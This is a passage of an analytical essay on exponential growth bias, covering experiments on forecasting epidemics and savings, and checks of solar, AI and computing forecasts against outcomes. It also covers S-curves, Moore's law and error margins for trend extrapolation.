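A person who extrapolated linearly would add 253 cases a day and expect the millionth case after almost 11 years. The median student expected it after a month. This is strong evidence against linear extrapolation, although a month is also a round period that people might name without calculating, and at 9% growth a day, the median answer was 90 days when the correct answer was 80. When Schonger and Sele gave the doubling time for that slower growth instead, the median answer was 80 days.

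Both changes also helped people judge a policy that cuts the disease's daily growth rate from 26% to 9%. The policy would prevent about 985,000 cases in the first 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students given the growth rates and 82,000 among those given the doubling times. When students were asked instead how long the policy would delay the millionth case, the median was 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times. The correct answer is about 50.

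Breaking the forecast into steps works in a similar way. In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told all the participants how many Americans had the virus and that the number doubled every three days. Half of them estimated the number after 15 days directly. The others first estimated it after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and their final estimates were 173% higher. They also supported social distancing more strongly. Over 15 days the number doubles five times, which multiplies it by 32, but people who forecast in steps only had to double it at each step.

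The evidence on charts is more mixed. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so even someone who extrapolates in straight lines should get it right. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five invented outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic charts, the guesses were close to the target for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, and better than with ordinary charts for the two slowest. For the three faster outbreaks, ordinary charts did clearly worse only if their axis ran up to 10,000, far above the cases so far, which makes an early outbreak look almost flat.

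However, the growth rates in these outbreaks fell a little every day, so the true lines flattened even on a logarithmic chart. Anyone who continued the average slope would have guessed too high. The good results may therefore come partly from two errors that cancelled each other out.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that earlier studies of charts disagreed because some asked people to read values and others asked them to predict. They showed 95 Lithuanian students of languages or computer science the same invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one of two kinds of chart.

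| Task | Correct on an ordinary chart | Correct on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read off Spain's new cases on day 6 | 86% | 42% |
| Say when Spain's daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country the Czech outbreak would follow | 60% | 96% |

The students were worse at reading logarithmic charts than ordinary ones, but better at using them to spot where a trend was going. When they estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10, they guessed too low from the ordinary chart and too high from the logarithmic one. The computer scientists did no better than the linguists at first. A short lesson helped both groups, and it helped the computer scientists more.

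People may also extrapolate better from numbers than from ordinary charts. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the three weekly counts as numbers and others to see them as a graph, and those who saw numbers made smaller errors. The ratios are easier to notice in a list such as 3, 7, 20 than in a graph whose first points lie along the bottom.

### Knowing about the bias

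By late March 2020, newspapers had explained exponential growth many times. After making their own guesses, the students in Schonger and Sele's study said how they thought most other participants had answered. Of those given growth rates, 83% believed that most others had guessed too low, as did 91% of those given doubling times. They were right, but most of them had also guessed too low themselves.

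Lammers and colleagues had more success with a three-sentence warning, which reminded participants that many people wrongly imagine growth at a steady pace. Participants' guesses then followed the real curve somewhat more closely. But the last sentence also stated that cases doubled every three days. This fact may have helped participants more than the warning did, and the experiment did not test the two separately.

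Living through a growing outbreak did not obviously help either. In Banerjee's sample, people from countries with over 1,000 cases made larger errors than people from countries with fewer than 100. The countries differ in many other ways, and Banerjee and colleagues speculate that people in the countries with more cases had heard more hopeful messages.

Expertise makes the typical guess more accurate, but individual guesses still vary widely. McGowan and colleagues gave 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology, nearly all of them academic researchers, 30 seconds to estimate what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5% annual interest. The right answer is €4,322, and the median guess was €4,500. But a quarter of the guesses were no higher than about €2,500, the answer with simple interest, and another quarter were about €17,000 or more. These experts knew they had to allow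 for compounding but could not judge how much it would add.

People with poor intuition about exponential growth might still manage if they knew when to ask for help. Levy and Tasoff tested whether they do. They paid participants up to $25 for an accurate answer to a randomly chosen question and nothing for an answer more than 50% off. Before the payout, participants said how much they would pay to see the correct answer. On average, they earned $11.33 without help, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70. By this measure, 86% of them were overconfident, and the most biased tended to be the most overconfident.

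They were also willing to pay about $4.50 for a spreadsheet. When Levy and Tasoff gave it to a separate group, average earnings rose only to $11.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People using a spreadsheet still have to know what to multiply. McGowan and colleagues had somewhat better results with a calculator designed to show how pension savings grow. Practice with it partly reduced the underestimation, mainly among better-educated people who had no pension.

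Levy and Tasoff conclude that the people who most need advice want it least. But in Stango and Zinman's household data, the more biased households used financial advice more and gained more from it. Perhaps people realize that they are bad with money in general but don't notice when they misjudge a particular sum.

### From epidemics to technology

Nearly all these experiments give participants a growth rate, a doubling time or a short run of clean figures, whereas someone forecasting a technology first has to choose what to count, and reasonable people can disagree about that for years. Forecasters also have more than 30 seconds to answer, and they can use a logarithmic chart.

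The size of the error also depends on how many doublings the forecast covers. Something that grows by 2% a year grows by a factor of 1.81 in 30 years, which is less than one doubling. A person who ignored compounding would estimate 1.6, only 12% too low, and uncertainty about the growth rate would probably matter more.

In most of these experiments, the researchers specify that the growth continues, so any guess below the exponential trend is a mistake. Technological progress isn't guaranteed to continue at the same rate. A forecaster who expects less growth than the past trend implies may be misjudging an exponential or may have good reasons to expect the trend to slow, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

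The participants also only had to name a number. The experiments above asked about money, cases and days, although Meikle and Bonner have asked people about technology itself. Urban's reader has to imagine how people will live after several more doublings, and could get every number right and still be unable to do that.

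## Forecasts of technology checked against outcomes

If people judged technology the way they judge savings and epidemics in experiments, most of their forecasts would be too low. Researchers can test this by asking ordinary people about technology, or by comparing published forecasts with what happened. Both methods reveal many underestimates. But some forecasts predicted advances decades too early, and some of the underestimates have little to do with assuming linear growth.

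### What laypeople expect of AI

For his 2018 dissertation, Meikle ran six online studies with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In September 2017, he asked 213 participants in what year computers or robots would manage, or had already managed, each of 12 tasks. By his count, AI had already done four of the tasks.

| Task | Median answer | Year AI did it, by Meikle's count | Answered "never" |
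|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Correctly identify types of cancer | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

This supports Meikle's hypothesis that people underestimate what AI can already do, but it may only show that they had missed the news. The program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, and someone who had not heard about it could give a wrong date without misunderstanding how technology grows. The evidence for the cancer item is also weak. It seems to be mainly a television report that IBM's Watson had chosen the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, and choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a cancer.

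Four other tasks were harder to predict in 2017, but one of them, writing news articles that people could not tell from human ones, is easier to judge now. The median participant thought computers would take until 2030 to do this, and 29% said it would never happen. In 2020 OpenAI reported that readers could identify short articles by its model GPT-3 about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On that evidence, the median forecast was about ten years too late.

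Meikle also expected laypeople to give later dates than experts for the arrival of human-level AI. He asked 388 people questions from two older expert surveys, and their answers did not support this hypothesis.

| | Laypeople: 50% chance by | Experts: 50% chance by | Laypeople: 90% chance by | Experts: 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
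| AI passes a one-hour Turing test | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and tries to tell whether it is a person. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, so the two groups had different evidence. Even so, people who could not say what AI had already done expected it to match humans sooner than the experts did.

Another study tested whether participants of this kind have exponential growth bias. Each of 455 people imagined a dollar growing at one of six annual rates, from 10% to 500%, and guessed its value after 20 and 40 years. Meikle measured each guess's error in dollars. At 10% over 20 years, the median error was $3.73. Someone who ignored compounding would make the same error by answering $3 instead of $6.73. The other median errors can be converted to guesses by subtracting them from the correct values, assuming those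 guesses were too low.

| Growth rate and period | Correct answer | Guess implied by the median miss | Answer without compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20 years | $6.73 | $3 | $3 |
| 10%, 40 years | $45 | $12 | $5 |
| 25%, 20 years | $87 | about $21 | $6 |
| 25%, 40 years | $7,523 | about $50 | $11 |
| 50%, 20 years | $3,325 | about $40 | $11 |
| 50%, 40 years | $11 million | about $135 | $21 |

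The implied guesses match simple interest only in the easiest question. In the others, they reflect some compounding but far too little, much as in the earlier experiments. Meikle concludes that accuracy falls as growth rates and periods increase. Dollar errors are weak evidence for this, because someone who always guessed half the right answer would also miss by more dollars at higher rates. But his conclusion holds because the implied guess falls from 45% of the correct answer in the first row to about 0.001% in the last.

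He does not show that people's errors about compound interest explain their errors about AI. He asked different people about each, so he could not check whether those who were worst at compound interest also gave the latest dates for AI. And if participants in general have the bias, they still expected human-level AI earlier than experts did.

### Unwelcome forecasts

People may also reject a forecast because they dislike it. This is a form of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers. Urban's three reasons for doubt do not include it.

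In Meikle's best test, 802 participants estimated how intelligent computers are compared with humans, and by what percentage computers improve each year. They then saw what their answers implied after 50 years. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was shown that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. A second group did the same with chimpanzees in place of humans.

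Agreement that computers would outdo humans averaged 4.29, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. The difference is small but in the direction Meikle predicted, and participants may not have thought that a human, a chimpanzee and a computer can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Even the group asked about chimpanzees stayed close to the middle of the scale, although computers that outdo chimpanzees don't threaten human pride. Perhaps they didn't grasp what their chosen growth rate implied, or perhaps they thought computers were improving by 50% a year but reasonably doubted that this would last for 50 years.

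In another study, 639 people rated statements such as the prediction that by 2060 machines will be able to do most of what humans can do today. Average agreement was 4.16 when the statement stood alone, 4.15 when it added that people would be free to pursue their passions, and 3.66 when it added that there would be mass unemployment. Participants could have given lower ratings because they disliked the forecast and rejected all of it, or because they accepted the part about machines but doubted that mass unemployment would follow.

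The last study has a similar weakness. Some of its 909 participants read that computers would help humans with essentially all jobs, and others read that computers would replace them. The first group agreed more (4.09 against 3.48), but these are forecasts of different events. Participants were also more willing to accept a forecast based on slow growth than one based on fast growth, even though the fast-growth forecast was for 2055. At the 50% annual growth they read about, 50,000 jobs in 2018 would become all 125 million by 2038, so 2055 was a conservative date. Meikle predicted that unpleasant consequences would worsen exponential growth bias but found no significant evidence of this.

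Meikle published a revised and much shorter version, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in 2024 with Bryan Bonner, his dissertation supervisor. It is six journal pages long. A University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, describes two experiments. One finding is that people reject unwelcome implications even when they predicted the growth rate themselves, which fits the design of the chimpanzee study. But the release also quotes a question that the dissertation did not ask, about how positive people feel about a future in which AI equals human intelligence. So the paper is probably not just a selection from the dissertation's six studies.

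The release also shows that even a specialist can get these numbers wrong. Meikle tells the interviewer that a penny doubled 64 times comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Changing the date of an unwelcome forecast seems to make little difference to people. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates worried respondents slightly more but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could disbelief in the forecast or views about welfare that never depended on AI.

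### Solar power

Solar power is the standard example of a technology that professionals underestimated, and the underestimates were large. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog essay, attributes them to a failure to consider exponential growth and predicts that people will make the same mistake about AI.

The best-known forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA projected solar capacity growth of 16–32% a year for 1998 to 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. The gap compounds, so ten years of growth at 38% multiplies capacity by 25, compared with almost 6 at 19%. Greenpeace's scenarios were also too low, so hostility to solar power cannot be the whole explanation. In 2010 the IEA expected 294 gigawatts (GW)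 of solar capacity in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world had about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025.

The energy analyst Auke Hoekstra drew a famous chart of these projections. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, and then projected that annual installations would stay flat. It was therefore extending the current pace, as Urban's "more clever" forecaster does.

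The agency gave a reason for the flat lines, though. They belong to a scenario in which governments keep roughly their present policies, and the agency assumed that policy drove the growth. Such a scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, which the agency need not think likely. Koomey objects that the flat lines don't follow even from the scenario's own assumptions. Solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of steady installations would make them much cheaper, and cheaper panels should sell better. And if existing policies had produced years of rapid growth, it is odd to assume that they would now produce none.

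The IEA had also considered the exponential forecast and rejected it. Its *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* applies a growth rate of 27% a year to the 97 GW that the world added in 2017, which would take yearly additions past 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The agency found this hard to believe because the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year.

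PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that the world added over 600 GW of solar capacity in 2025. The extrapolation that the agency dismissed, growth of 27% a year from 2017, gives 656 GW for that year, within about a tenth of the result. It was less accurate for 2020, for which it gives almost 200 GW. Actual installations were about 135 GW at around that time, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The extrapolation may also prove much too high after 2025, because additions grew by only about 12% that year. Another five years at 12% would bring them to roughly 1,060 GW in 2030, half the extrapolated figure.

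Commercial forecasters made similar errors. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120–125 GW until 2024. BloombergNEF's highest forecast for 2021 was 157 GW, which it later raised to 209 GW.

The IEA kept forecasting that growth would slow even after it began to correct itself. In 2016 it significantly raised its five-year forecast for renewables but still showed growth slowing down, according to *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016). Its October 2025 forecast for solar was close for that year, at nearly 600 GW, and had installations dipping slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine, 2025). One scenario in its latest Outlook again has yearly additions stall at about the 2024 level, pv magazine reports, this time because so much solar power is difficult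 to fit into electricity grids.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University reviewed every Outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022. In a column for pv magazine, they report that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were far too low. All three want a fully renewable energy supply, so they have little reason to overstate the agency's accuracy. Forecasters who extend the current pace would be expected to get these results, because energy demand does not come close to doubling within a typical forecast, while solar capacity doubled every two or three years.

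People who habitually expected exponential growth would have made errors elsewhere. In 2017, onshore wind power was about 30% cheaper than large solar plants, and its costs were still falling. Yet the world added only 44 GW of onshore wind that year, down from a record 65 GW.

### Experts against trend lines

A formula that extrapolates a constant percentage change has no exponential growth bias. If that bias explained the underestimates, such formulas should forecast technological progress roughly correctly.

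In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts, made up to ten years earlier, came from interviews with experts and from four statistical methods that project costs from past data. The statistical methods' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

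But for five of the six technologies, both the experts and the statistical methods predicted costs that were too high. The experts may well have underestimated exponential change, but that bias cannot explain the error in the statistical methods, so costs must have fallen faster than their past trend. Elena Verdolini, who worked on the comparison, says in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it "remains to be seen" whether this will continue. Her colleagues add that the comparison covered few technologies, all from one period and not independent of one another.

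Solar costs keep surprising the people who build such models. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) projected that solar modules would continue to get about 10% cheaper a year, with a margin of error based on the method's past accuracy for many other technologies. The model in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) overestimates solar costs for every country shown, even when compared with the same data that went into it.

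*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that experts are often seriously overconfident, so the true value falls outside their stated range too often. This problem is separate from whether their forecasts are too high or too low. Wider ranges would contain the true value more often, whatever the shape of the growth.

Specialists can also forecast exponential progress correctly. Meikle recalls that biochemists planned in 1990 to decode the human genome in 15 years, after decoding one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At a constant pace, the work would have taken thousands of years. They counted on computers getting faster, and they finished in 13 years.

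### Contests on AI progress

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI would do on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and a group of experts when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

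| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by mid-2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Best MMLU score by mid-2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold, experts | 2030 | 2025 |

The best score on the MATH benchmark was 7% when the forecasting contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this forecast surprisingly bold. A Google model scored 50.3% three years ahead of the forecast date.

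These forecasters were badly wrong because they missed a sudden jump, not because they assumed linear progress. They expected scores to rise at a steeply accelerating rate, from 7% to 13% in the first year and to 52% three years later. A test score also cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. On another of Steinhardt's benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

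Steinhardt then made his own predictions for mid-2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports how they and others turned out. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. He seems to have learned a good deal from a year of being wrong. But two benchmarks are not much evidence, especially as the same language models drove progress on both.

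A broader set of questions shows no such lean towards caution. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto cites an earlier review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon.

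### Forecasts that came too early

AI has a long history of forecasts that were too early. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. All three were founders of the field and knew the technology as well as anyone. They had seen programs prove theorems and play draughts, but they had no measured trend from which to estimate how far those programs were from general ability.

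A more recent example, about self-driving cars, comes from Meikle's dissertation. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said "2025 or 2030". Meikle then asked 100 people online, whose median answer was 2055, and suggested that laypeople might be in for a surprise. But 2025 has passed with self-driving cars covering a tiny share of American miles, and 90% by 2030 looks out of reach. The laypeople may still be wrong, but so far their median answer looks more accurate than Russell's. Elon Musk was further off when he predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

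Kurzweil's record matters more here because Urban relies on him. Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade a similar list, and they found fewer than half to be true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Vague wording explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers', since graders can disagree about whether computers are "commonly" used for something. Most of the failed predictions described things that had not happened yet. Kurzweil predicted the growth of computing power fairly well, but he expected people to turn it into working products, and to adopt them, much sooner than they did.

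Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In early 2026, they compared its first year with actual events and estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development predicted to take two years takes about three. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Progress that year was still fast by most people's standards, so a forecaster can be right to expect rapid change and still overestimate its pace.

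One claim that Urban took from Kurzweil was that the world would make as much progress between 2014 and 2021 as in the whole of the twentieth century. It is very hard to believe that this happened. Antibiotics, aeroplanes, television and computers all arrived in the twentieth century, and most homes got electricity. The seven years to 2021 brought mRNA vaccines and much better image recognition and machine translation, but homes and streets changed little.

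Urban also wrote that if Kurzweil is right, people may be as astonished by the world of 2030 as the man from 1750 was by that of 2015. 2030 has not arrived yet, and AI has changed a great deal since he wrote. A visitor from 2015 would be amazed to hold a conversation with a computer today, but they would still recognise our phones and cars.

### What separates the two errors

Most of the underestimates above are about something narrow and measurable, such as gigawatts, the cost of a solar panel or exam marks. The overestimates are mostly about a machine that can do everything in some broad category, or a technology that has replaced an older one almost everywhere. Driving shows why the second kind takes longer. A car that can handle most roads still has to handle rare and dangerous situations, and regulators have to approve it. Americans also keep their cars for well over a decade, so even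 if every new car sold from tomorrow drove itself, old ones would cover many of the miles for years.

This would explain how Meikle's participants could have underestimated progress on news articles while Russell overestimated progress on cars. It also suggests that a forecaster can extrapolate computing power correctly and still be wrong about daily life, as Kurzweil often was.

The pattern is tentative because nobody chose these cases at random. People write about solar forecasts because solar power surprised them, and about Simon and Minsky because their confident forecasts turned out wrong. Forecasts that were about right attract little comment. To estimate fairly how often people err in each direction, we would need a large set of questions fixed in advance. The closest thing to one here is the set of Metaculus questions on AI, where forecasts showed no clear bias towards expecting too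 little progress.

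## When the trend bends: S-curves and the case for cautious extrapolation

Continuing an exponential can be as wrong as continuing a straight line. In the earlier example of a quantity that grew from 1 to 8, a ceiling of 16 made the straight-line forecast right and the exponential forecast more than four times too high. A forecaster therefore wants to know early whether a trend is exponential or the start of an S-curve, but this is difficult to tell, and the formula for the logistic curve shows why.

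### Early data and the ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling C reaches, at time t, the level

x(t) = C ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − h))),

where r is its starting growth rate and h is the date at which it gets halfway to the ceiling. Long before h, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves plain exponential growth,

E(t) = C × e^(r(t − h)),

which is the path the quantity would have followed without a ceiling. Dividing x by E gives, after a line of algebra,

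x ÷ E = 1 − x ÷ C.

So the quantity falls below its early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has already reached.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Early exponential on the same date | Shortfall | Early doubling times since the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 900% | 90% | 9.8 |

Suppose two technologies have ceilings 100 and 1,000 times their present levels. Their data lie 1% and 0.1% below an exponential, respectively. Hardly any real series is clean enough to show this difference, even though the technologies will end up a factor of ten apart. The price of solar modules, for example, typically strays from its trend by about 15% in a single year.

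The growth rate gives no better warning than the level, because it falls below its early value by the same share as the level falls below the exponential forecast. A technology that started out growing at 40% a year still grows at about 36% at a tenth of its ceiling, and that drop could be mistaken for a slightly weak year. If the early doubling time was two years, the exponential forecast is twice the actual level about six years after that point, and ten times the actual level another six years later.

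Forecasters can fit an S-curve instead of an exponential, but then they have to guess the ceiling. *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020) reviews a book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil that shows the difficulty. Earlier writers had fitted an S-curve to the number of works Mozart composed over his life and concluded that he had used up 91% of his creativity when he died at 35, and that he must have written 18 unpublished works as an infant. Smil found four other growth curves that also fit the catalogue well, but their predictions for Mozart's total by age 50 range from fewer than 800 works to more than 1,300.

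In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends. Growth curves were still among the most popular methods, but specialists have not generally agreed on which curve is best.

### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil replies that successive S-curves add up to an exponential. In his 2001 essay he calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When engineers had got most of what they could out of one, the next was ready to replace it.

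Whether a sum of S-curves is exponential depends on how high the curves are and when they arrive. Imagine that a new technology arrives every decade, goes through its S-curve, and adds its ceiling to the total.

| Ceilings of successive technologies | Total after each decade | Shape of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | linear |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 60, 100 | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
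| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10, 110, 1,110, 11,110 | close to exponential |

Kurzweil's argument depends on the last row, where each technology outdoes its predecessor by about the same ratio and arrives after about the same interval. If the ceilings keep multiplying by ten but the gaps between technologies get longer, the total grows more slowly than an exponential. So the stacking argument explains how exponential growth could continue after any one technology reaches its limit, but it assumes the regular pattern that makes the total exponential.

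In computing, that pattern has held up well. *How predictable is technological progress?*, by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, cites long-run studies in which computers improved even faster than exponentially. Smil thinks most technologies improve less regularly. According to Curtis, Smil describes progress in steps, with fast growth when a new material or design arrives and then a plateau that may last a long time.

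The sum of the curves may also have a ceiling. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is known for arguing that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites his warning that people who extrapolate an accelerating trend may overlook how likely it is to flatten. Past data cannot rule out a ceiling, since a total at 1% of its ceiling would be only 1% below an exponential. For the same reason, a forecaster who accepts the warning still doesn't know whether the bend is two doublings away or twenty.

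Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, goes further and argues against the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This claim depends on exponential or hyperbolic growth continuing for a very long time. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, which a few years of fast growth, especially early in a field, don't provide.

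He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

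Bottlenecks can hold back progress even when most of a process improves. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the program will never run more than ten times faster.

Thorstad also objects that large gains in computing power have produced only modest gains in what computers can do. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power went with linear improvement in performance. This objection is weaker than it looks, at least for chess, because the rating scale is roughly logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above scores about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds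 of winning. Whether progress is linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it.

Thorstad's objections make it hard to believe that growth will continue for dozens of doublings, but they are much weaker against a forecast of two or three more. Improvements may be getting harder to find, but an industry can keep up its rate of progress for a long time by putting more effort into research, as chipmakers have more or less done.

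### What has kept Moore's law going

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Thorstad gives 3,500 transistors for one of the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for one of 2022. That is growth by a factor of 33 million, or 25 doublings in 50 years, which is exactly on schedule. (The 2022 figure matches Apple's M1 Ultra, which joins two chips in one package. Anyone who insists on a single chip would count one doubling fewer.)

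Part of the explanation is that smaller transistors are faster and use less power, and each computation costs less. But manufacturers also had to spend more and more on research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping transistor counts doubling at the same pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, as Thorstad reports.

Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, so it doubled roughly every ten years while transistor counts doubled every two. The exponential growth in transistor counts depended on this exponential growth in research. If the industry had cut its research in 2014 back to the level of 1971, transistor counts would by this measure have started doubling every 36 years.

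Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling as an equal amount of progress, and their result depends on this choice. If they counted transistors instead, researchers would appear to have become far more productive. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, which multiplied them by about three million. Research effort grew 18-fold, so a unit of research in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as it did in 1971. But counting doublings is the right choice for extrapolating Moore's law, because the forecast is a number of future doublings and somebody will have to fund each of them.

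To continue at the same rate, the industry would need another eighteenfold increase in research by 2057. It might manage that, but the number of researchers and their funding cannot grow 7% a year indefinitely unless the whole economy does. New factories already cost billions of dollars. Engineers also face physical limits: densely packed transistors overheat, and quantum effects become a problem when transistor parts are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end in the 2020s and most of the others think it has already ended.

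Smil agrees that transistor counts will probably grow more slowly. But according to Curtis, he expects computing power to keep rising rapidly, helped by more specialised chips and perhaps by photonic and quantum technologies. This is Kurzweil's argument on a small scale, and it may well be right. It also means that one forecaster can correctly predict a slowdown in the industry by counting transistors, while another correctly predicts no slowdown by counting computations per dollar.

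### How far a trend line can be trusted

To try to estimate a margin of error, which arguments about ceilings and new paradigms do not provide, Farmer and Lafond measured how well simple extrapolation would have worked in the past.

Their forecast is easy to make. Take the logarithm of a technology's cost, work out its average yearly change over the last few years, and assume that this change continues. On a logarithmic chart the forecast is a straight line starting from the latest cost. Their model of how costs behave is called a random walk with drift:

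log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise,

where μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and the noise is different every year.

In a random walk, shocks to cost persist. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 20% more expensive, all later forecasts start from the higher price, and next year's shock is added to it. The usual approach instead fits a trend line to all the data and assumes that costs scatter around it, so they soon return to the line after a bad year.

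Errors therefore grow with distance, for two reasons. The yearly shocks add up, and the forecaster has only an estimate of μ, so any mistake in it repeats every year. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ, then

average squared error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m).

The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ² ÷ m term comes from the error in estimating μ. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K. K is also an estimate, so the formula needs a further correction, which is important when m is small.

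| Years ahead | Typical error, using 5 past changes | Typical error, using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.7 |

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each possible year in the other 53 records, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the recorded costs.

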